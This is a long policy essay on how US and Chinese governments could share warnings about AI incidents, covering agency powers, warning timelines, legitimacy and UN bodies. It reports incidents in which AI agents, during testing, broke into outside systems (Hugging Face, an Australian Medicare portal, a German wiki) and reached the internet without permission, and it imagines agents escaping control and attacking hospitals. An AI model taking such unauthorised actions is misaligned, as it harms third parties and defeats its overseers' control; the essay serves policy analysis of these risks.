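The US government already has some of the necessary expertise and powers within the same agency or department. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, so one body has both the specialists and the clearances for part of the problem. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, also houses export-control officials, who became involved in an order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The order shows that Washington can restrict a model quickly. But it relied on export law, which is better suited to keeping a product from foreigners than to stopping an AI agent that has already escaped control.

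China divides the same functions differently. The CAC has real power before release because developers of foundational language models must pass a security assessment and register their services. The industry ministry deals with technical standards, the state planning commission with investment and infrastructure, and the police and state-security ministries with cybercrime and intelligence. The armed forces have their own system for following commercial breakthroughs. Asia Society describes this fragmentation as deliberate, since Xi has balanced senior leaders against each other instead of giving one of them responsibility for all of AI.

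China's technical knowledge is mostly in research institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has testing skills. But the United States has put the academy on a trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward counterpart. Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers have worked as deeply inside their country's AI companies as CAISI has in America, or that they can test models under classified conditions. China may therefore have more power than the United States to intervene in AI development, but understand the technology less well.

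An American specialist might understand an incident within an hour but find nobody to authorise a warning, while a Chinese official might have the authority to send one but not realise that he should.

### Is mistrust the real obstacle?

Asia Society argues that mistrust and competition remain fundamental, and that weak institutions explain why agreement between leaders doesn't turn into cooperation. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) puts more weight on the rivalry. It points to fiercer competition between the US and Chinese AI industries after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and to basic disagreements over priorities, including the role of the United Nations.

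The record of crisis lines suggests that calls go unanswered because of mistrust. When China refused to take a call from US defence secretary Lloyd Austin in 2023, both defence ministries had qualified staff and a clear chain of command, so a better testing agency would have made no difference.

The 2024 Geneva round is harder to interpret. Asia Society blames its failure to survive the change of administration mainly on the generalist diplomats and White House staff who ran it. That seems too strong, because a new president with little interest in the talks would probably have dropped a dialogue run by engineers as well. However, the American testing institute survived the same transition, under a new name, while the State Department post that had helped lead the talks did not. Technical bodies may last longer because they have work to do between meetings.

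The strongest evidence for the institutional argument is that weak institutions can block warnings even between allies. If an American developer reports an incident only to California's government, the federal government can't warn Britain or China about it, and mistrust doesn't explain the failure to warn Britain. Mistrust can make a government unwilling to speak or listen, but even a willing government may have nothing accurate to say if its institutions are weak. Weak institutions are the bigger obstacle for the test finding, where the receiver mostly needs technical facts. In the hospital breach, mistrust becomes the bigger obstacle as soon as B asks whether the attack was deliberate.

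Efforts to close the gap can also deepen mistrust. Beijing already tends to see American AI companies as part of the US security state, and an evaluation process led by security agencies will seem to confirm this. Because the June benchmark is classified, American officials can't tell their Chinese counterparts what level of cyber capability they consider dangerous, which makes a shared trigger harder to write. Chinese researchers also face suspicion when they argue that assessing a model's safety requires access to it, since people in Washington can easily see this as an attempt to obtain the technology.

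### What a tiered arrangement demands

A leaders' line can open with just an interpreter, a secure connection and an aide who is allowed to wake the president, because a president can usefully ask for time without knowing the facts. A tiered arrangement needs more at home before it can start, because technical staff have no reason to call until they know some of the facts.

Each government needs an office with the right to receive companies' reports, including reports of near misses, and rules that let the office share some of their contents with a rival government. California's SB 53 allows the state to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. Federal officials would have to decide for themselves which trade secrets and security details they may disclose, preferably before an incident, because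 lawyers who first consider the question during an emergency will probably say no.

The agencies also have to agree on who speaks for them. Washington has to settle a contest over that role, which the June order left open, and Beijing has to bring its security ministries into an arrangement fronted by diplomats. The United States also has to deal with staff turnover, since the leadership of many agencies can change every four years. A leader's personal aides change too, but a new president needs only a briefing to use a telephone, while a new desk officer has to learn the definitions and forms and get to know the people at the other end.

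In a long crisis, the difference between what a leaders' line and an expert channel need at home is smaller than it looks. A president who promises facts by the evening will need the same reports, specialists and legal permissions as the expert channel would. A leaders' line lets governments put off arranging these, and they may discover what is missing in the middle of an incident.

### Which comes first

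This could be a reason to fix domestic reporting before opening a channel. A government that hears about only some incidents might give its rival a false sense of security, and each side could mistake the other's ignorance for concealment. Suppose an American AI agent disables a Chinese hospital, and Washington says nothing because the developer never told it. That silence looks worse if a channel exists, because Beijing will assume that Washington could have used it.

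Karson and Koh accept that reporting systems are underdeveloped in both countries and that poor visibility could cause misperceptions. But they argue that AI risks are growing quickly, a channel takes time to negotiate, and waiting for domestic reporting to mature may take too long. Asia Society doesn't really defend waiting either, and hopes the dialogue itself will push both governments to build the institutions they lack.

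The case for starting now is stronger, because even a partial channel does some good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 serious incidents occur each year, and that Washington learns of 3 in the first year, 5 in the second and 7 in the third as reforms take effect. Opening a channel now, rather than in three years, would mean Washington could report 15 of the 30 incidents that occur in the meantime.

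Each government could still misread the other's silence about an incident, but they can reduce that danger with little effort. Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue in which governments would routinely share information, including on domestic governance. Each side could use this to explain which incidents its companies must report, to whom and by when. Chinese officials would then know that an American developer can lawfully take 15 days to tell California about some incidents, and that Washington may never hear of them.

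Washington could also get reports directly from developers without waiting for Congress. SB 53 lets California designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rules if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter and is meant to address catastrophic risk. The federal standard need not require any report to the state. If a federal agency issued suitable guidance and California accepted it, developers could choose to report to Washington instead. Developers that chose this option and then failed to report would still break California law.

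## How fast can a warning reach someone able to act?

A developer can report an incident to the right office and still be too late. Up to seven stages separate the start of an AI incident from a decision by the other government:

- *Detection:* someone notices the problem and works out whose system is causing it.
- *Company report:* the developer tells its government.
- *Triage:* officials judge how serious the report is.
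- *Agreement between ministries:* departments settle what they will tell the other government.
- *Transmission:* the message goes out.
- *Triage by the recipient:* the other government's officials check and interpret it.
- *Decision:* somebody with authority chooses what to do.

The total should include the time taken to detect an incident, because the damage starts when it begins. A strict test of a channel would leave that time out, since no warning can be sent until the incident is detected.

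Two incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to time most of the early stages of a warning. In both, OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems during internal training or testing. Both were accidents during AI research, which Melanie Sisson of Brookings, speaking to VOA, distinguished from deliberate attacks. No state was hiding an operation, so the delays came from the ordinary workings of companies and agencies.

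### Hugging Face, July 2026

Most of the dates for the first incident come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about activity on the company's own systems. OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

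Detection therefore took nine days, from the start of the attack to the identification of the attacker. OpenAI wasn't looking for the first eight, and once its staff began to investigate, they needed about a day. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that they found out when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face knew what had happened, and OpenAI had the evidence of who did it, which the two companies connected through that request.

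OpenAI could have known much sooner. In late May one of its teams saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident from 5 July did not grasp the significance of this, and testing resumed once staff had made repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. Escalation failed here within a single company, without the added obstacles of national borders or distrust between rivals.

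If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the four days from 16 to 20 July would have been the most dangerous part of the incident. Beijing would have known about the attack and could have asked Washington whether an American organisation was responsible. American officials who checked with OpenAI on the 17th would have passed on a sincere but false denial.

The evidence for this last week is weaker than for the attack itself. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its findings. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, covered only 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request. The investigation therefore did not cover the delay in identifying the attacker, which began at the end of that period.

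### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The warning took much longer in the Australian case, which is also better documented. In November the government presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in eastern Australia. The table uses Australian dates.

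| Stage | Dates | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection by OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Company report | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email waits unread | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
| Triage by Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 11 to 15 September | 4 |
| From the agency to the minister's advisers | 15 to 17 September | 2 |
| From the minister's advisers to the prime minister's office | 17 to 19 September | 2 |

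OpenAI took 83 of the 92 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days, counting from an American start date to an Australian end date. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, possibly a few days earlier, so the lengths of the first two stages are approximate.

OpenAI might never have found the Australian incident without the Hugging Face attack in July. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company found the activity while reviewing earlier training and testing after that attack. The 54 days are therefore weak evidence of how long detection usually takes, because they come from a case that somebody eventually looked for.

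OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It did this before the people who ran the portal knew about the security hole. Services Australia still had to do its own checking afterwards, and the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

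A meeting between senior figures didn't produce a warning either. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally told the government about the incident, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had by then known about it for weeks, but it is unclear whether Altman knew.

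The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes. It arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday. Staff read it on Friday afternoon, began validating it on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. They escalated the case but marked it as low impact. That rating was reasonable as far as the data was concerned, since nobody has found that the agent saw any patient's records. But Marles later called the incident the first known case of an AI agent getting into the Australian government's systems without authorisation. A rule requiring staff to consider whether an event was unusual, as the health regulations do, would have given them a reason to move faster.

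The most useful decision was to take the portal offline, which Services Australia did at 6 pm on 15 September, four days before the prime minister's office heard about the problem. The agency's executives had agreed on this among themselves, two days before they briefed the minister's advisers. The government's part took less than six days, not nine, if measured by when the warning reached someone able to contain the problem. The Australian AI Safety Institute heard on the 19th, the same day as the prime minister's office, and a minister's aide had to ask whether the agency had involved the institute.

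OpenAI has since shown that companies can shorten the reporting stage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours the week before. If those 48 hours also ran from internal discovery, a change of company policy cut the time from discovery to warning from 29 days to two. OpenAI says it has also begun to monitor models in real time during tests, which addresses the detection stage, but outsiders can't yet judge how well that works.

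Legal deadlines apply to the same stage. A 15-day limit running from 12 August would have expired on the 27th and saved 14 of the 92 days, and a 72-hour limit would have saved 26. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew. Australia has accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, but it has not said how long companies will have to report. The review behind that recommendation was asked to examine reporting thresholds and escalation pathways, according to the *Terms of Reference* published by the prime minister's department (PM&C). Its findings remain unpublished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so there is no official verdict on which stage was most at fault.

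Even where companies have a duty to report incidents, outsiders may be unable to find out how quickly they did so. After OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026).

### A warning that takes 76 hours

Neither case involved a message between governments, so the later stages need an invented example. Its events move far faster than those in the Australian case. An agent from country A starts to cause trouble in country B at hour 0, and A's government warns B's.

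| Stage | Hours | Ends at, one stage after another | Ends at, with an early alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Company report | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Triage | 6 | 54 | continues alongside |
| Agreement between ministries | 12 | 66 | continues alongside |
| Transmission | 1 | 67 | 49 |
| Triage by the recipient | 6 | 73 | continues alongside |
| Decision | 3 | 76 | 52, provisional |

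Removing both triage stages, which people who want leaders to handle everything usually complain about, would save 12 hours, or about 16%, but B's leader would receive an unchecked report after 64 hours. Detection and company reporting take 48 hours, and no arrangement between governments shortens them directly. Halving that time would save 24 hours, twice as much as removing triage, without making the report less reliable.

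A faster line would save even less time. Karson and Koh list speed among the gaps in existing American-Chinese channels, which is a fair criticism of lines such as the Defense Telephone Link, where arranging a call can take 48 hours. But once transmission takes only an hour, a better connection can save at most that hour. Their proposed channel would help more by sending the message to people who can understand it, which shortens triage by the recipient, and by settling in advance what officials may disclose. If both measures fully succeeded, they would save up to 18 hours.

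The last column of the table shows a different remedy. When the company's report arrives at hour 48, the triage desk immediately sends a copy, marked as unverified, to the duty office of A's leader. That office has standing permission to send a short alert to its counterpart in B. B's leader, or an aide with the authority, can make a provisional decision at hour 52, such as holding back any reply until the facts are known. This is 24 hours (about 32%) earlier, and the experts have just as long to check the report.

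The permission matters more than the copy, because if the alert stops at A's own duty office, the total falls only from 76 hours to 70. The ministries can start negotiating during triage, but B hears nothing until the talks end.

Early alerts also pass on false alarms that triage is meant to remove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the desk receives 100 reports a year, of which 10 are serious, and that triage would send up 9 of the serious ones and 5 of the others. Copying every report to the duty office would catch the one serious case that triage misses, but would add 85 false alarms. The desk could instead copy only those reports where a system is still running and the other side might take the incident for an attack. If 20 reports qualify and 6 of them are serious, the duty office receives 14 false alarms, and the other 4 serious cases go up at the normal pace. This seems reasonable,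 because a case in which nobody suspects an attack can usually wait a day.

The sender of an alert can also be right that there is a problem but wrong about what it is. The alert should therefore contain only what somebody has observed, and it should expire at a set time unless the sender confirms it. In the example, 24 hours after the alert arrives would be long enough, because B's experts will have finished checking the full message by then. Without an expiry time, a leader could keep a mistaken alert in mind long after the engineers had closed the case.

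### When the leader already knows

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1.23 am on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, heard about an accident within hours. Officials evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on the afternoon of the 27th. On the morning of the 28th, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination, and Swedish officials began asking where it came from. The Soviet government, which had told other countries nothing, made its first public statement that evening, about 67 hours after the explosion.

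Sending reports straight to the leader would have saved almost none of those hours, because the leadership already had the reports. Most of the delay came while the government was agreeing on what to tell others. The early reports to Moscow reached Gorbachev quickly but wrongly described the reactor as intact. That error may have made silence look more defensible on the first day than it was.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted that September, addresses the decision to warn other countries. Governments must report "forthwith" any accident whose effects could cross a border, without waiting for confirmed harm abroad or an explanation of the cause. Each state must also name a contact point available at all hours. An American-Chinese agreement could copy all of these requirements.

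However, the convention sets no deadline in hours and leaves each government to judge whether its own accident qualifies. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. No state reported the release. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, and Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were harmless, so the failure was mild, but it suggests that a duty to notify gets hesitant governments to report and does little to change the minds of those determined to stay silent.

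### Experts or political caution?

The World Health Organization's emergency declarations are a better test of whether expert advice slows leaders down. The director-general decides after hearing from a committee of outside specialists, so we can compare the time before the committee met with the time the committee took.

| | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WHO announces or picks up the outbreak | 23 March 2014 | 31 December 2019 |
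| Expert committee first meets | 6 August 2014 | 22 January 2020 |
| Emergency declared | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
| Days before the committee met | 136 | 22 |
| Days from first meeting to declaration | 2 | 8 |

In the Ebola case, the experts took two of the 138 days. The director-general, Margaret Chan, could have convened them months earlier. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails showing that senior officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, found the delay unjustifiable. Political caution better explains the delay, but the cautious officials were health officials, many of them doctors, so this case doesn't clearly separate experts from politicians.

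COVID-19 is a more mixed case. The committee met on 22 and 23 January, but its members were divided and did not recommend declaring an emergency. Some thought it was too early, partly because the rules allowed only a full emergency or none. A later panel, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency at that first meeting. If so, the experts' hesitation delayed the declaration by about a week. But they had limited evidence, much of it from the Chinese government, which had confirmed human-to-human spread only on 20 January.

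In both outbreaks, most of the delay came before anyone formally asked the experts, so the committees were not its main cause. A tiered arrangement can prevent this if the experts are allowed to start work and send an early alert without waiting for a leader to convene them. The split committee also illustrates why an alert should be separate from a declaration. A member who would not vote to declare an emergency on 22 January might well have voted to tell governments to prepare for one.

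The declaration had less effect than either panel would have liked. Many governments had the warning but waited until March 2020 to take strong measures against COVID-19, so the remaining delay was in the last stage, their own decisions.

### Incidents faster than any chain

Some incidents would be over before hour 52, let alone hour 76. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. An Australian government advisory reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes attack timelines shrinking from days to hours. Burke's figure measures how soon attacks begin, not how long they last, so it can't be compared directly with the 76 hours. Still, an attacker who needs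 10 hours to use a new flaw will be inside many systems before the company in the example finishes its report. Even an early alert could come hours too late for the command-network intrusion.

The usual answer is for leaders to decide in advance what a duty officer or network operator may do immediately, and to hear about it afterwards. The Australian executives who took the portal offline had that freedom in practice. It worked because the action caused little disruption, was easy to reverse and affected only their own system.

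The same limits make sense for formal authority. An operator could cut a compromised machine off from the network, and a government office could order a company to suspend an agent for a fixed number of hours. Neither should be able to disable servers in another country, even to stop an attack in progress, because the servers' owner may see this as a new attack.

The longer a duty officer would have to wait for a minister's decision, the less evidence he needs to justify suspending an AI agent himself. Suppose an out-of-control agent does $1 million of damage an hour, and suspending any agent costs $2 million. If the minister would take 20 hours to decide, suspending the agent at once is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is out of control is above 10%, since 10% of $20 million is $2 million. If the minister would take 4 hours, the threshold rises to 50%. Advance authority can therefore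 partly substitute for fast escalation, and a government that can't speed up escalation should give its duty officers more freedom to act.

Officials will hesitate to use such authority if they expect blame for a mistake. *A harder target*, a newsletter essay on Australian cyber defence, argues that the federal government should be liable when an automated change takes a treatment plant offline, because small operators would otherwise refuse protection whose risks they cannot price. The same argument applies to a hospital that disconnects itself because of a foreign alert, or a developer that suspends a harmless agent because the government told it to.

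All of this is hardest to apply to nuclear command. Isolating part of the network may stop the intruder, but it may also cut the president off from his forces, and he might interpret the silence as the first effect of an attack. Engineers and commanders would have to determine in peacetime which connections they can do without.

### The case for slowness

Checking a warning before acting on it can be worth the delay. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the Middle East, senior officials suspected Iraq, and President Clinton was told of their suspicion. Investigators took about three weeks to establish that the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. A leader who had acted on the initial suspicion would have retaliated against a country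 that was not involved.

Attribution is the part of an early report most likely to be wrong and the most dangerous to get wrong. In the hospital breach, B's technicians can see within minutes that traffic comes from servers in A, but not whether A's government, a company's stray agent or a criminal who rented the servers is behind it. If that first observation reaches B's president as "A has attacked a hospital", later corrections have to change a belief he already holds and may have repeated in public.

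People also get simple facts wrong. KBIA's report of Albanese's remarks, two weeks after OpenAI's email, dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do. The error was harmless and may be the reporter's. But in a dispute over whether an intrusion came before or after a military exercise, the wrong month could make an accident look like a reprisal.

Haste also causes problems at lower levels. Services Australia's staff called in penetration testers before they closed the portal, which was prudent because the inbox attracts hoaxes. If every emailed warning took a public service offline, attackers could shut services down by sending false ones.

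None of this justifies 29 days of private validation, because OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August that its portal had a weakness while still investigating how the agent had behaved. A government can likewise send the technical facts within the hour and name the responsible party once somebody has evidence. Karson and Koh's rule against attribution would also make their channel faster, because officials could send a message before establishing who was responsible, which takes the longest.

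## Who should decide, and who should be consulted?

Australia is not part of the channel that Washington and Beijing are setting up. If American officials used it to warn China about an agent like the one that got into the Medicare portal, Australians facing the same danger might hear about it later, from the company or a newspaper. This is a practical problem as well as a question of fairness. Companies, legislatures and other governments have to carry out much of what the two sides decide, and they may refuse if they don't accept how the decision was made.

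### Three questions about legitimacy

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguishes government "by the people", where a decision is legitimate because those affected had a say in it, from government "for the people", where it is legitimate because it served them. Scharpf used this distinction in *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) to interpret a fall in average trust in the European Union, from 57% in September 2007 to 33% at the end of 2012. The euro crisis hurt many people who had little say in how governments handled it. People who accept an institution mainly for its results can quickly stop accepting it when the results turn bad.

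The meaning of "having a say" is less clear when the people affected disagree. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) describes two answers, seeking the widest possible agreement or letting the majority decide. Among states, seeking the widest agreement gives each government something close to a veto, while majority rule would let more than 190 governments outvote the two whose companies build most of the leading AI systems.

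The third question, whether the procedure was open and fair, comes from Vivien Schmidt, who studies European integration. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) calls this "throughput" because it concerns what happens between people's input and the final output. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) lists efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness as criteria. Outsiders have even more reason to care about the procedures of an incident channel, because it lacks the parliament and court that the EU has.

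Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, set a standard of legitimacy for cross-border bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They think global democracy is out of reach for now and the consent of states is not enough, since many governments don't represent their people and weak ones may have no real alternative to signing. They ask for the continuing consent of democratic states, respect for basic human rights, a reasonable match between what an institution claims to do and what it does, and benefits that no feasible alternative would provide. They also want outsiders to have enough information to check and contest its work. A US-China channel could meet this standard with only two members, one of them undemocratic, if other democracies accepted it and nothing better was available. It would be much harder to defend if outsiders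 couldn't find out how it worked.

Expert bodies tend to do best on procedure, because they can publish their methods and let others repeat their tests. But nobody elected them, and a technical decision often includes a choice about who bears a risk. Suppose specialists in A and B agree to keep the test finding secret for 60 days while the developer fixes the model. That may well be the right decision, but people in a third country are exposed to the danger during that time, and they had no representative when it was made.

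Leaders can claim a mandate from their own citizens, although Xi faces no competitive election and an American president has no mandate from Australians. Leaders' procedures are also usually the least open. In Shenzhen, for example, outsiders could rely only on Bessent's account of what the presidents had agreed about military decisions.

A tiered arrangement can combine the experts' procedures with the leaders' mandate, but it can also make it unclear who is responsible. If a warning goes out late, the minister can say that the experts never raised it, and the experts can say that it met none of the criteria the minister had approved. Keeping a log of who decided what, and when, would take little effort and make both excuses easier to check.

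### The case for two members

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to UN panel figures quoted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The two governments therefore have authority over about 90% of that computing power, but only about a fifth of the world's people live in their countries. If incidents mostly start where the computing power is, a channel between the two would cover most of the likely sources, but most of the people who could be harmed would have no government in it.

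Even two-party talks can be hard. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to separate itself from Moscow to agree to it. In a larger forum, Russia could have blocked the sentence, and China could have let it do so. Sullivan concludes that nothing can replace direct talks, even modest ones, between governments.

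The voluntary channel that Karson and Koh designed for IAPS is bilateral, and its modest requirements suit that format. Each additional member would have to accept the same definition of an incident, name a host and agree on what to keep confidential. Some would also want to discuss subjects that Karson and Koh deliberately excluded.

Secrecy is another reason to warn few governments. If each government warned had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaking the warning before engineers fixed the weakness, and leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two governments, 33% with 20, and 98% with all 193 members of the UN. Real governments differ, and a few careless ones would account for most of the risk, but the risk would still grow quickly as more governments were warned.

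These arguments support leaving the first hours of an incident to the two governments most involved. They give much less support to letting those two alone decide what counts as an incident, or how long everyone else must wait to learn of one. CICIR, a Chinese state-linked think tank, argued in May that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards an effective framework. That may be right, but other countries would still want some influence over what the framework contains.

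### Who else has a claim?

States that bear the harm from AI systems they did not build have the strongest claim to be consulted, or at least to be warned. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai goes further. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she argues that a few technologically advanced countries should not run AI governance among themselves, and that developing countries need a place in it. She also rejects frameworks defined by the United States alone, so her argument for wider participation partly supports China's own interests.

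Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first global meeting on AI governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress. These demands are reasonable, but an incident channel can't provide computing power or training. If every affected state helped to write the channel's agenda, discussion might shift towards access to AI, as it did at the AI summits.

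Legislatures have a claim to a say because an executive can't supply everything a channel needs. Congress controls the budget of the American testing centre and would have to pass a law to place any general duty on companies to report incidents. An arrangement based in law may also survive a change of president better than the Geneva talks did. Congress already has some right to information under the Case-Zablocki Act, which requires the executive to send it the text of international agreements. Since September 2023 the act has also covered significant non-binding agreements, with exceptions that include many military and intelligence arrangements. Officials may therefore have to show Congress any detailed procedure they sign for the channel.

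The public would currently have trouble judging the American side's work because the framework for government access to new models before release is secret. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that Congress and many organisations, including the centre itself, have demanded its publication, and that lawsuits seek to force it. China's state broadcaster CCTV made a similar complaint in a post in late August, saying that Washington should investigate its own companies, publish the rules it applies to them and submit them to outside audits before it asks China to disclose risks.

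CCTV was presumably trying to score a point, since Beijing publishes little about its own security decisions. But foreign rivals and domestic critics would want to read some of the same documents. A published reporting rule would help American voters see whether their government was doing its job and Chinese officials judge what Washington's silence meant.

### Leaders and their other disputes

A leader's approval makes agencies cooperate, but leaders seldom meet to discuss only one subject. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, mentions AI safety after trade, drugs, the return of illegal immigrants and online fraud. Xi called for more coordination on AI risks, then told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan.

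The timing makes these connections harder to avoid. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened technology restrictions days before the summit and that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, and the wider trade truce has a January deadline. Officials will be trying to name contact offices for AI incidents amid these disputes and deadlines.

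The AI channel is likely to last longer if the two sides attach fewer subjects to it. Suppose five disputes each have a 10% chance of collapsing into open hostility in a given year, and any collapse would suspend the channel. If the disputes are independent, the channel has a 41% chance of being suspended that year, compared with 10% if only one dispute could suspend it.

Linking AI talks to other issues can also help produce an agreement. A government that sees little value in the talks may accept them in return for something else, and only leaders can easily trade across ministries. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in America's AI lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions, according to The Straits Times. But bargaining becomes dangerous once the channel exists, because a government could use it for extortion. For example, A might learn that an agent is heading for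 hospitals in B and delay the warning to win a concession on chips.

Chinese analysts have proposed ways to keep the subjects apart. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and to start with emergency contact points between agencies. Five days after her article appeared, American agencies accused the six Chinese firms of distillation. The New York talks went ahead anyway, so a public accusation doesn't always stop a meeting, though in this case both presidents wanted that month's summit to succeed.

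Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, argue that scientists and companies can make talks less political by keeping them focused on tests and safety methods. They noticed that most participants in unofficial US-China talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military. Including more engineers would probably help the regular dialogue, but it would not stop a president from closing the channel. The agreement should therefore say that warnings continue when other contacts stop. Either government could break that promise, but it would look like it was choosing to withhold safety information.

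### The United Nations route

The UN has set up two bodies that divide the work roughly into tiers, with experts preparing evidence and governments discussing it. The General Assembly resolution that established both, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers only civilian AI.

| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
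| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part |
| Task | Assess existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share lessons |
| Output | One report a year, plus briefs on particular themes | A summary by two co-chairs |
| Frequency | Continuous work over a three-year term | Up to two days a year |
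| Power to make rules | None | None |

To promote fairness and limit conflicts of interest, the Panel's selection rules allow no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer, exclude UN staff, and require members to keep disclosing their financial, professional and personal interests. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call, according to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts*. The UN secretary-general proposed the list, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. One chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and the Panel is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

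The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The preliminary report warns that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that the evidence may become clear too late for them to act on it. Under its mandate, the Panel must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its co-chairs made no recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This protects the experts' credibility but leaves the difficult choices to governments.

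The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In a statement published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026), the Estonian co-chair had hoped Geneva would bring "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where countries founded the UN. The meeting's summary called for more capacity, protection of human rights and children, and better cooperation, but the meeting created no duty to warn anyone about an incident.

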